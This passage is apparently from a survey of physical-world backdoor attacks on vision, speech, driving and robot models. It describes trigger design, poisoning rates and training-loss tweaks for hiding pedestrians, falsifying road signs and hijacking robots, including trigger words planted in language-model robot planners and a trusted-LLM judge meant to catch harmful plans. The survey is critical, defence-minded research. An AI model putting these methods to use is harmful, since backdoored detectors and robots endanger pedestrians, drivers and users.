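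Wang and colleagues compared their attack, VSSC, with eight older ones by printing triggered test images and photographing the prints. At a poison rate of 5%, VSSC had an ASR of 97.6% with a red flower inserted into pictures of dogs, and 93.3% with nuts inserted into pictures of food. The ASR of the BadNets patch fell to 0% on dogs and 6.7% on food, which agrees with Li and colleagues' findings about patches in a fixed place. Blending had an ASR of 26% on dogs and 33% on food. WaNet reached 76% on dogs, but that model classified only a third of the clean pictures correctly. The figures are consistent with tests on 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance, but the gap between VSSC and the rest is far too large for that.

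A photograph of a print is an easier test than a photograph of a real flower. Wang and colleagues took 100 photographs of each real object and used them to test models whose training data contained only generated versions of the objects. The results for ResNet-18 were as follows.

| Poison rate | Red flower | Harness | Nuts | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| 10% | 79% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
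| 20% | 83% | 79% | 80% | 72% |
| 30% | 89% | 83% | 81% | 83% |

At the lowest poison rate, moving from a printed flower to a real one cut the attack success rate by about a third. In the Chicago study, pasted sunglasses transferred to the real world much better, probably because the attacker had pasted a photograph of the same pair that people later wore. An image generator draws a different flower each time, and none is the real flower the attacker will hold up to the camera. The attacker doesn't have to take photographs but therefore needs more poisoned images, which gives a defender a better chance of finding some.

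### From ten faces to a working system

The ten volunteers made it possible to study physical triggers, but a model that distinguishes ten people isn't much like a commercial face recogniser. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), by Dao, Doan and Wong, describes a larger dataset with 12,675 clean photographs of 100 people and 9,790 photographs of ten people wearing seven different triggers. A second dataset covers 46 animal species and includes photographs of cats next to real objects such as a tennis ball.

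Dao and colleagues argue that a model can memorise a digital patch but has to learn what varied photographs of a real tennis ball have in common.

They also removed the wrong labels, which are the most obvious weakness of the earlier attacks. In their example, an employee wants the system to mistake them for the chief executive when they wear a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker photographs the employee in the sunglasses, then makes faint changes δ to a few correctly labelled photographs of the executive. One version of the attack chooses these changes to minimise

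‖average of f(photographs of the employee in sunglasses) − average of f(x + δ)‖²

where f gives the latent representation and x is a photograph of the executive. This resembles Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack, but it matches the average of many real photographs instead of one edited picture at a time. Neither the sunglasses nor the employee appears in the poisoned photographs. Dao and colleagues report that in the hardest physical settings the attack even outperformed mislabelled photographs. In return, the attacker needs access to the training data and has to know the victim's architecture, and the backdoor works only for the chosen employee.

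All of these models, including Dao and colleagues', are closed-set classifiers, which choose among a fixed list of people in the training data. Most face recognition in use is open-set, meaning that the system turns each face into a latent representation and compares it with that of a stored photograph, so it can recognise people who were never in the training data. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoor attacks that succeed on closed-set classifiers perform poorly on open-set systems. They made backdoors work on open-set systems, with both physical and digital triggers, by designing a new loss function. An attacker who can only contribute photographs can't change the loss function, so the data-only attacks that worked on the ten volunteers may not threaten most face recognition in use.

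## Physical triggers for object detectors on the road

A face recogniser gives one answer for each photograph. Driving requires knowing what is around the car and where, so a car uses an object detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An attacker can therefore target the boxes and scores as well as the classes, but on a road the trigger may be far away, moving and only a few pixels wide in the image.

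### Wrong labels, vanished objects and invented ones

A detector usually predicts several overlapping boxes for the same object. Many detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Researchers measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

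Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the side, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A prediction normally counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the real object's box is at least 0.5.

The annotations on a detector's training images give a box and a class for every object. An attacker who poisons the data usually changes these annotations to suit the goal of the attack.

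| Goal | Change to the annotations | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Keep the box but change its class | An 80 km/h sign comes out as 110 km/h |
| Vanished object | Delete the box | A pedestrian gets no box |
| Invented object | Add a box where there is nothing | A car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there |

BadDet, the 2022 attack that introduced these goals for detectors, also has a version in which one trigger changes the label of every object in the image. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes backdoors that overload the detector with false boxes or stop it from detecting anything, and uses objects such as a basketball as triggers.

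Hiding an object from a detector is hard because the detector proposes many boxes for each object, and the attacker has to suppress all of them (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Dangerous Cloak*).

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

A blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front, which cost about $3.50 online, worked as the trigger. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the experiment in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. They filmed three volunteers in the blue shirt and in black and yellow versions of it, cut the videos into frames, and drew a box around everyone except the person in blue. They then added 552 of these frames to about 14,000 ordinary photographs, a poison rate of just under 4%.

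For the test, they used a phone to film 17 videos in six kinds of setting. The attack counted as successful in a frame if no box overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. None of the people who wore the trigger in these videos had appeared in the training images, whereas the Chicago face study used the same volunteers for training and testing.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) in each setting. The averages exclude one video in which everyone walks away from the camera, which hides the bear. YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN uses two stages.

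| Setting (greatest distance) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | Faster R-CNN, training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (2 m) | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| Corridor (5 m) | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Rotating camera (1 m) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Open outdoor area (7 m) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 5.3% | 95.0% |
| Car park entrance (8 m) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 100% |
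| Crowded sports ground (10 m) | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 3.0% | 88.5% |

Poisoned data was enough to backdoor the one-stage detectors, and accuracy tests did not reveal the backdoors. Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or gets their location wrong. The backdoored YOLOv3 scored 86.1 on ordinary photographs, compared with 86.2 for a clean one.

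Fifty of the poisoned frames showed the shirt in poor light or far away. Without them, the average ASR for YOLOv3 was 86% instead of 98%, and in one of the crowd videos it was only 58%.

The backdoor rarely activated by accident. When the wearer walked away from the camera, the detector missed them in 5 of 661 frames. Shirts in other colours with the same bear had no effect, even when the colour was not in the training images. Three blue shirts with other designs hid their wearers in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. The training images included correctly annotated shirts in other colours but none with other designs. Ma and colleagues expect that adding some would reduce the 14.5%.

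### Why the two-stage detector resisted

Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. To train the first stage, the program compares candidate regions with the annotations and treats those that overlap no annotated box as background. There are too many background regions to use them all, so it takes a random sample. A person wearing the trigger who has no annotated box counts as background, and Ma and colleagues argue that the sample includes them too rarely for the model to learn the trigger.

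An attacker who controls training can fix this. Ma and colleagues gave the wearer a box after all, but made the program count every region that overlapped it closely as background. They also added a term to the loss:

feature loss = average difference between F(x) and F(x with the wearer painted over)

Here F gives the latent representation of a poisoned image x. The term trains the network to represent a picture of the wearer as if a plain grey block had replaced the wearer. The average ASR rose from 14% to 94%, and clean accuracy did not change.

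The backdoor also kept working, though less often, after a user trained the model further. When Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet to also recognise elephants and stop signs, the ASR fell from 99% to 79%.

Earlier researchers had printed T-shirts with adversarial patches, which work on a model without a backdoor. Ma and colleagues quote success rates of 64% indoors and 47% outdoors for the best-known example. A planted trigger has a large advantage, although the comparison is rough because the videos and detectors were different.

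Ma and colleagues warn about self-driving cars that fail to detect people in a company's uniform, but their videos are better evidence about security cameras. Nobody in the videos was more than 10 metres from the camera, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.7 seconds. To avoid a pedestrian, the car has to detect them from much farther away, where the bear on the shirt would be far smaller in the picture. The experiment doesn't show whether the shirt would still work at that range.

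*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) addresses the change in size by scaling the trigger to the size of the object during training, when the attacker also adds simulated physical noise. Ma and colleagues note that the attacker must control training and that the paper's videos mostly show one person at a time.

### Road signs filmed from a moving car

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the road tests in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They fixed a phone to a dashboard and drove at 30 to 80 km/h past real signs carrying a Post-it note or a flower sticker, filming from 10 to 60 metres away. They also flew a drone 20 metres above moving cars with a sticker on top. They released 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, some in full sun and some in shade.

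These conditions are much harder than those on a sports ground. If the note is 7.6 centimetres wide and the camera has a 70-degree field of view, the note covers about 21 pixels of a 3,840-pixel-wide frame at 10 metres, but only three or four at 60 metres. Many detectors shrink the frame before processing it, which leaves even fewer pixels. At 80 km/h, the car covers the 50 metres between those two points in just over two seconds.

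Doan and colleagues found that the usual poisoning method, pasting a digital trigger onto training images, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these scenes. This was surprising because pasted sunglasses had worked on face classifiers. However, a face recogniser receives a cropped face at a fairly constant size, while a detector has to find both the sign and the note in a wide view of a street.

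Doan and colleagues' own method, MORPHING, did work. The attacker collects pictures of objects with the trigger on them, divides each training image into a grid, and inserts some of the pictures into empty squares. The poison rate is the chance that an empty square receives one. Inserting pictures this way probably helps because the training data then shows the trigger in many places and against many backgrounds, without the attacker having to film new street scenes. Doan and colleagues report that the method also works with correct annotations or with triggers that are invisible in the training data.

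In their demonstrations, the note makes detectors label give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and a sticker makes them label cars as motorcycles. In other demonstrations, detectors draw no box around stop signs, give-way signs and T-junction signs. They report that existing defences were poorly equipped to stop the attacks.

However, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that MORPHING needs both a separate collection of objects and images with enough empty space to hold them. Images of a crowded street may not have enough space.

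### How a success rate of 99% misled

Dunnett and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers had measured wrong-label attacks. The usual ASR is the share of triggered objects that get a box with the target class. But a detector can draw two boxes around one object, so it may label a stop sign as both a speed-limit sign and a stop sign.

They therefore added a second measure, the true detection rate: the share of triggered objects that the model still detects under their correct class. They re-ran BadDet on COCO, a large set of photographs of everyday scenes, with a one-stage detector called FCOS. The ASR was 99.45%, but the true detection rate was also high, at 75.94%, so the model must have given at least three quarters of the triggered objects both the correct label and the attacker's.

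A car's response to two contradictory labels depends on the rest of its software, and a cautious system might stop anyway. We can therefore infer much less from an ASR of 99% for a detector than for a classifier, where a wrong answer replaces the right one.

Measures of vanishing attacks had a similar problem. Some researchers had put the trigger on every object in a test set and reported the drop in mAP. One attack from 2023 cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 3.75, low enough to suggest that almost every object had vanished, but Dunnett and colleagues counted the objects one by one and found that only 44% had. The rest of the drop in mAP came from other errors, such as duplicate boxes and phantom boxes close to the real objects.

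Their own attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model still recognises a triggered object:

penalty = Σ −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

total loss = detection loss + λ · penalty

The sum runs over every predicted box whose IoU with a triggered object exceeds a set value. Here z is the box's score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z is 3 above the threshold, the box adds about 3.05 to the loss. If z is 3 below, the box adds only about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the true-class score down until it falls below the threshold, after which the penalty has little further effect on it.

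The same penalty works both for making the model mislabel an object and for making it miss the object, because the poisoned annotations determine what replaces the true class. If they give the object another label, the ordinary detection loss pushes the model towards that label. If they give it no box, the loss pushes the model towards background, and the model misses the object.

On COCO with FCOS, BadDet+ kept the ASR at 99.28% and cut the true detection rate from 75.94% to 2.78%. It lowered mAP from the clean model's 39.2 to 38.2, a smaller drop than BadDet caused.

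### The same attacks on real signs

Dunnett and colleagues then trained models on street photographs with a digital blue square as the trigger, and tested them on Doan and colleagues' images of signs with a real blue note on them. The first figure in each cell is the ASR for a wrong label, and the second is the true detection rate, which the attacker wants to be low. The DINO detector is unrelated to the image network DINOv2.

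| Detector | BadDet | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80% / 81% | 77% / 83% | 85% / 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94% / 99% | 76% / 84% | 90% / 27% |
| DINO | 80% / 22% | 42% / 34% | 82% / 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 82% / 22% | 74% / 30% | 68% / 31% |

BadDet+ was clearly the best attack on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but the older BadDet did better on YOLOv5 by both measures. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors train. YOLOv5 and DINO match each real object with one prediction, so a changed label mostly replaces the true one. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions with the same object, and some of these can keep the true label. YOLOv5's loss also already penalizes the true class heavily, so the extra penalty in BadDet+ adds little and may make training less stable.

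The table is hard to reconcile with Doan and colleagues' main finding. BadDet uses ordinary digital poisoning, yet on DINO and YOLOv5 it carried over to real signs about 80% of the time and usually removed the true label. It also outperformed MORPHING. The two groups used different training settings, and Dunnett and colleagues grouped the signs into broad classes, which may have made the task easier. For now, it seems safer to conclude that digital poisoning is unreliable against detectors in real scenes than that it fails.

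Making real signs vanish was harder. BadDet+ succeeded 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the detector, compared with 93% to 98% with a digital trigger. MORPHING, which Dunnett and colleagues had adapted to make any kind of sign vanish, succeeded 8% to 55% of the time on the real signs.

BadDet+ requires the attacker to control training, because the attacker has to change the loss function. Dunnett and colleagues also poisoned half of the training images in their main experiments. They argue that control of training is necessary, because no amount of poisoned data made the older attacks reliable on all the detectors. Even when they poisoned every image they could, BadDet still left duplicate labels on FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

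They also say that vanishing attacks are consistently unreliable unless the attacker can influence the training process. The T-shirt is a counterexample, since it hid people from three detectors with poisoned data alone. But the T-shirt covered much of a nearby person and had to hide only one class of object. Dunnett and colleagues' square was a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, and had to hide objects of any class. An attacker who can only poison data probably needs a large trigger and a narrow goal.

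Retraining the models on 50 or 100 clean images, a few percent of the original set, did not reliably remove BadDet+. In most cases, the attack still made the models miss more than 40% of triggered objects. Compressing the test images helped little unless it was strong enough to damage ordinary detection too.

### A mug anywhere in the picture

The note and the T-shirt have to be on the object they affect. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger that works anywhere in view. They photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into training images at random sizes and positions. The mug could then make the model label every object "person", for example, or fill the area around the mug with detections of objects that don't exist.

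Their preliminary tests show why the variation matters. They trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a 50-pixel patch always placed in the top left corner. The ASR there was 87%, but it fell below 10% when they shrank the patch to 10 pixels. To measure the effect of position, they moved the trigger across each test image in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the ASR over all positions. The next table gives averages over six attack goals.

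| Attack | ASR in the top left corner | Average ASR over all positions |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, fixed position in training | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| DETOUR | 94.2% | 91.4% |

With a larger mug, 70 pixels across, DETOUR averaged 87.4% over all positions. The attacker controls training and poisons 30% of the images to make the detector mislabel objects and 70% to make it miss them.

Liu and colleagues call the attack practical, but they tested it by pasting pictures of the mug into COCO photographs. These tests varied the mug's size, angle and position, but not the lighting, blur or objects in front of it. Their measure for wrong labels also has the weakness that Dunnett and colleagues had just described, because it counts an image as a success if at least one object gets the target label, even if the true label is still there.

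### Two objects together as the trigger

A trigger object such as a mug or a basketball could turn up in a scene by chance. Some newer attacks, including *CIS-BA* (2025) and *Phantom*, instead use the way objects interact as the trigger, so no single object has to look unusual. In principle, an attacker could choose a particular arrangement of a person and a bicycle, and neither would activate the backdoor alone.

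*Phantom* hijacks non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes and so decides which of several overlapping boxes the rest of the system receives. If a backdoor can make a wrong box win, this step deletes the correct one, and the model does not have to suppress every prediction for the object. *Phantom* reports that the attack can cause wrong labels, misplaced boxes, missing objects and invented ones, and that it remains effective in physical environments. A trigger made of a combination of objects would be hard to search for, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of objects. But as with everyday objects, a common arrangement would set off the backdoor by accident.

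### Laser sensors and complete vehicles

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A printed pattern makes a poor trigger for LiDAR because the points mainly record shape and distance. Attackers have instead used common objects as triggers, poisoning a small number of point clouds so that the detector responds to the points the object adds.

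An attacker can also choose a trigger for its material. How strongly a surface reflects a laser depends on its roughness and on the beam's angle, which the attacker can't know in advance. The attacker therefore uses a model of how rough surfaces scatter light to approximate the strength of the reflection independently of the angle, and adjusts the number of LiDAR points to the distance. Researchers have tested this method on LiDAR data recorded outdoors.

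Tests on recordings don't show how a working car would respond. Ma and colleagues, Doan and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues all used real objects, but they measured the boxes a detector drew and did not test a complete driving system. Such a system typically tracks objects from frame to frame and may compare the camera's results with LiDAR, radar or a map. If a trigger hides a pedestrian in 95% of frames, a detector processing 60 frames a second still detects the pedestrian about three times a second. That might be enough for the software to keep track of the pedestrian, unless those detections cluster at the wrong moment. A false speed limit that lasts for two seconds could also conflict with the map.

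The closest test on a vehicle involved lane detection, a related task in which the model finds lane markings. Researchers planted a backdoor that responds to ordinary traffic cones and shifts the detected lane, which could send a car off the road or into oncoming traffic. They tested it on real autonomous vehicles and on public datasets.

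## Triggers in ink, heat and sound, and against robots

Bystanders can see triggers such as traffic cones, mugs and T-shirts, which also activate the backdoor whenever they come into the camera's view, even if the attacker would rather wait. Some researchers have therefore looked for triggers that people can't see or hear and that the attacker can switch on and off.

### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

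In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) triggered the backdoor with a heart drawn on a traffic sign in fluorescent ink. The ink is transparent in ordinary light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp, which an attacker could hide in roadside bushes or fly in on a drone. They chose a heart because it resembles common graffiti.

The attacker controls training. Yuan and colleagues photographed the glowing heart in various conditions, generated intermediate versions with a video-interpolation program, and pasted the results onto pictures of signs. To keep the heart inside a sign of any common shape, they limited its width to

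s = hw / (4h + 2w)

where h and w are the sign's height and width. On a sign 60 cm square, the heart is 10 cm wide.

They tested the attack with 104 phone photographs of real signs, with the camera and a 120-watt lamp both 5 metres away. The targets were two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 94% and 100% for hiding a sign, getting a blank board recognised as a stop sign, and getting another sign recognised as a stop sign. The table shows how conditions affected the last attack on the two vision-language models.

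| Condition | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test (1,000 lux, 120-watt lamp) | 100% | 96% |
| Brighter surroundings (3,000 lux) | 90% | 84% |
| Weaker lamp (40 watts) | 89% | 88% |
| Sunny weather | 96% | 94% |
| Fog | 88% | 92% |

Daylight is probably a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. Direct sunlight is tens of thousands of lux, and the attack was already weakening at 3,000 lux. The good result for sunny weather is therefore hard to explain unless the signs were in shade.

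Distance also limits the attack. The ASR fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, and the attack may fail if the lamp is that far away. Yuan and colleagues argue that cars act on a sign only once they are close to it, but they tested only the recognition models, not a complete vehicle.

The lamp lets the attacker choose when to activate the backdoor, but a red heart that someone else painted on a sign might also activate it accidentally.

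### A heated signboard

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation, so a trigger can change temperature without looking any different to a passer-by. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, attached an electric heater to an ordinary signboard. The device cost less than $5, and the attacker could control it remotely. For their images, they estimated how temperature in degrees Celsius determines brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

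brightness ≈ 0.000142 · T⁴ − 15.5

The board has a brightness of about 56 (dark grey) at 26.6 °C and about 245 (almost white) at 36.8 °C. The attacker only has to poison data, by adding images of the board and changing or deleting the annotations of nearby cars.

At first, boards outside the chosen temperature range activated the backdoor more than half of the time in digital tests. Yin and colleagues fixed this by adding correctly annotated images of boards at other temperatures. Correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas had similarly reduced false alarms in the face-recognition experiments.

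The physical test used a thermal camera driven around a car park, with the device next to some of the cars. The first figure in each cell is the ASR for making the detector label a car as a person, and the second is the ASR for making it miss the car.

| Backdoor set to work at | Board at 26.6 °C or below | Board at 36.8 °C or above |
|---|---|---|
| 26.6 °C or below | 98% / 98% | 6% / 9% |
| 36.8 °C or above | 7% / 9% | 97% / 96% |

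In another version, a fixed camera filmed a board by the road, and the board's temperature determined how far the attack reached. In images 1,420 pixels wide, the attack affected cars within 400 pixels of the board when it was cooler and within 600 pixels when it was warmer. The attack success rate was 94% to 98% within these distances and 5% to 7% beyond them.

These figures show that a real thermal camera can pick up the trigger and that temperature can work as a switch. They are weak evidence that the attack would work in other places, because the detector was trained and tested on frames from the same scenes. The air temperature was 30 to 32 °C, and the board might be easier or harder to detect on a winter night. Yin and colleagues did not report how success varied with distance from the camera.

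### Sound above the range of hearing

*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used a 21 kHz tone, slightly too high for people to hear, as a trigger for speech recognition. The attacker mixes the tone into some recordings of spoken words and changes their labels to a target word such as "off". With under 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate on audio files was close to 100%. Splitting a short tone into five pulses spread over the recording made it more effective.

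The tone can be recorded only at a high sampling rate, because digital audio can't represent frequencies above half that rate. Speech recognisers usually take 16,000 samples a second, which captures nothing above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues had to convert their recordings to 44,100 samples a second so that they could add the tone. Some public speech services accept such recordings, but a filter that removes inaudible frequencies would stop the attack.

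They also played the tone to an Android phone running a backdoored model that recognised ten words. In a silent room, the attack worked reliably from a laptop only when the phone was right next to it, but with cheap home-cinema speakers the ASR was above 80% at distances up to a metre. When somebody spoke, the voice usually drowned out the trigger, although the attack worked better if the speech was quiet. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can insert a command nobody spoke, but not that they can reliably change one that a user is speaking.

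*Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) used everyday background noises as triggers for backdoors in Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out that a simple defence, voice activity detection, can weaken this attack. It picks out the parts of a recording that contain speech, and the noises are unrelated to speech. The same defence would probably block a tone played in a silent room.

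Attackers have ways around both obstacles. *Hidden in Plain Sound* describes an attack whose training data includes the sounds a microphone records when somebody plays specially prepared ultrasound nearby. The recorded sounds are not ultrasonic, so a low sampling rate should not remove them. Other attackers change features of the speech itself, such as its pitch or speed, and *You Are the Trigger* uses the speaker as the trigger.

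### Driving assistants that answer in words

In some experimental driving systems, a vision-language model recommends what the car should do based on a camera image, and conventional software turns the recommendation into steering and braking. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that made such models recommend sudden acceleration or braking when an everyday object, such as a red balloon, appeared in the image.

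The attacker supplies the finished model. An image editor adds the trigger object to 3,000 road photographs, and a language model rewrites the original answers, so that "slow down" becomes "accelerate suddenly". The attacker trains the model on each edited picture together with its unedited original, which has a safe answer. When trained without these originals, the model recommended the dangerous action for nearly every ordinary picture.

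The balloon made LLaVA-1.5 recommend acceleration on 89.5% of edited test images, compared with 1.1% of ordinary images. Ni and colleagues then used 100 real photographs of people holding balloons and 25 each of traffic cones and footballs. The balloon had an ASR of 92% for acceleration, and the lowest rate for any object was 65%. (The 65% must be for the cone or the football, but 25 photographs can't give exactly that rate, so one of the published numbers is slightly wrong.) The attack failed more often in cluttered scenes.

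Retraining the model on 3,000 clean images almost eliminated the football backdoor. Ni and colleagues call this defense impractical for companies that rely on outside models, but the attacker also needed 3,000 images.

These tests scored written answers to single pictures. They don't show whether a car would accelerate, since the software that carries out the recommendation might block acceleration towards a pedestrian.

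### Objects that take over a robot

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and repeatedly outputs small movements. For a typical arm, each output is seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

An attacker can activate a backdoor in such a model through the scene or through the instruction. Anyone who can enter the room can put a trigger object on the table, but a trigger word has to get into the instruction, which normally comes from the user.

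Objects are very effective triggers against robots. In simulation, *BadVLA* (2025) used a red mug to stop a robot arm from completing its tasks, with an ASR above 93% on every set of tasks. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a detector that runs while the robot works, shows three attacks on a robot that should be putting groceries in a basket. BadVLA makes the arm move away from the groceries, DropVLA makes the gripper open at the wrong moment, and GoBA makes the arm pick up a "toxic box" and carry that instead.

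Making a robot carry out a long task of the attacker's choosing is harder. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 4% of the recorded demonstrations. They added an object to the scene and the word "magic" to the instruction, then replaced the movements with those for another task. In simulation, the arm completed the attacker's task 75%, 52% and 48% of the time with three models. On the longest tasks, the first model's rate was only 19%.

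Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with a blue cube and the word "magic" as the combined trigger. The arm completed the attacker's task, such as putting fried chicken in a rubbish bin, 50% of the time. This is one of the few backdoor tests that run from a real camera's input to physical movement. But it covered only one arm and a few tasks in a laboratory, and the attacker needs access to both the scene and the instruction.

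Success rates for attacks that make a robot fail look much higher partly because failure is easier to cause. Li and colleagues counted every uncompleted task as a success for those attacks, including any the robot would have failed anyway.

Newer attacks make the trigger less conspicuous or use less poisoned data. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of an ordinary object as the trigger, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses the contact state of a legged robot, so the camera need not record the trigger. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) takes over a robot's whole sequence of movements by poisoning only 1% of the data. It does this by optimising the texture, size and position of a three-dimensional object. Ordinary-looking triggers still carry a risk of accidents. *Robot Collapse* (2024), which attacks robots built from separate modules, reports that its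 backdoor sometimes confuses similar-looking objects.

A defender who detects a takeover must also decide what the robot should do next, because dropping a heavy object could be dangerous. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains the robot to hold still. In its tests with GoBA's box, a response counts as a safe stop only if the gripper stays within 3 cm of where it was, releases nothing and causes no accident.

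### Trigger words for robot planners

Other robots use a language model to write a plan, which separate software carries out. In October 2026, Binghamton University publicised MuTRAP, an attack on these planners, and PROTEA, a defence.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that sends its instructions to a large language model on a central server. A developer adapts the model to a task such as kitchen work, without changing the model itself, by training a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors that goes in front of each instruction. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies poisoned data for training it, and later adds a trigger word to an instruction.

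Al Nahian and colleagues chose the trigger words by optimisation, which reduced accidental activations when they planted many at once. Unrelated words activated the backdoor 71.6% of the time with ten triggers from earlier research, and 2.5% of the time with ten optimised ones.

With two optimised triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 97% and 100% on seven language models. The ASR here measures the share of harmful steps in the written plan, so a plan to find a knife and pick it up would score two thirds even if the robot never cut anything. The household simulations tested only ordinary instructions, to check that the backdoor did not interfere with normal tasks.

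The physical evidence is a demonstration without a success rate. Given the instruction "serve apple herical", a robot arm put a toy apple on a board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes a demonstration with the letters "CF", a standard trigger of the kind that the optimised words were meant to improve on. Either way, the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how an attacker would get the word into a user's instruction or whether a commercial robot's safety systems would intervene.

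*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, trusted language model to judge each step before the robot acts. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then updates the description after every step. This should help detect harm spread over several steps, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away.

Patel notes that the university's announcement gave no detection rate, but the original paper gives one. The table compares PROTEA with asking the same model to judge the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

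| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% / 94% | 81% / 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% / 86% | 75% / 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% / 96% | 69% / 95% |

The simpler check worked better for these models, because judging steps in isolation led them to flag harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA helped three other models, two of which had missed about half of the harmful plans when they judged each plan as a whole. In a home, where almost every plan is harmless, a much larger share of the alarms would be false than in the tests.

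Altaweel and colleagues tested these judges by writing harmful steps and inserting them into household plans. They didn't test the judges on plans from a planner with the MuTRAP backdoor. MuTRAP's plan to cut a hand is so obviously harmful that a judge would probably catch it, but an attacker who expected a judge could choose something subtler. PROTEA also works only on written plans, so it can't check a vision-language-action model that turns camera images directly into movements.

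## Exposure of developers and users, and what they can check

Every attack described so far requires access to the training data, the training process or the finished model. Researchers can assume that the attacker has this access. For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry to find out how often a real attacker would have it. The survey ran from April to July 2023.

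### How exposed practitioners are

Most respondents (71.6%) said that outsiders had no access to their training data, while 6.6% said that third parties could access it. A backdoor attacker also has to submit inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of respondents, about 13 people, allowed outsiders both kinds of access.

These figures understate the exposure, because training data that is closed to outsiders may have come from the open web. Of the respondents with closed data, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% got more than half of their data from public sources.

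Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 32 papers on backdoor attacks that an earlier review had collected. Some of the survey figures are upper limits because the answer options did not match the ranges in the review.

| Share of the training data | Papers in which the attacker altered this much | Respondents who got this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 0 | Under 30.3% |
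| 10% to 30% | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 30.3% |

The range that researchers studied most was therefore the rarest in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it appears in the table, though, because an attack that alters 10% of the data could also work against a company that gets half of its data from the web. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of respondents.

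That estimate holds only if the attacker controls everything the company takes from public sources, which is unlikely. The expired web domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year covered only 0.01% of one dataset. Attacks that need well under 1% of the data are more relevant, and researchers have since developed many of them.

Downloaded models expose more developers to attack. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Fine-tuning featured in 12 of the 32 papers. Most respondents (88.8%) also used open-source code to develop their models.

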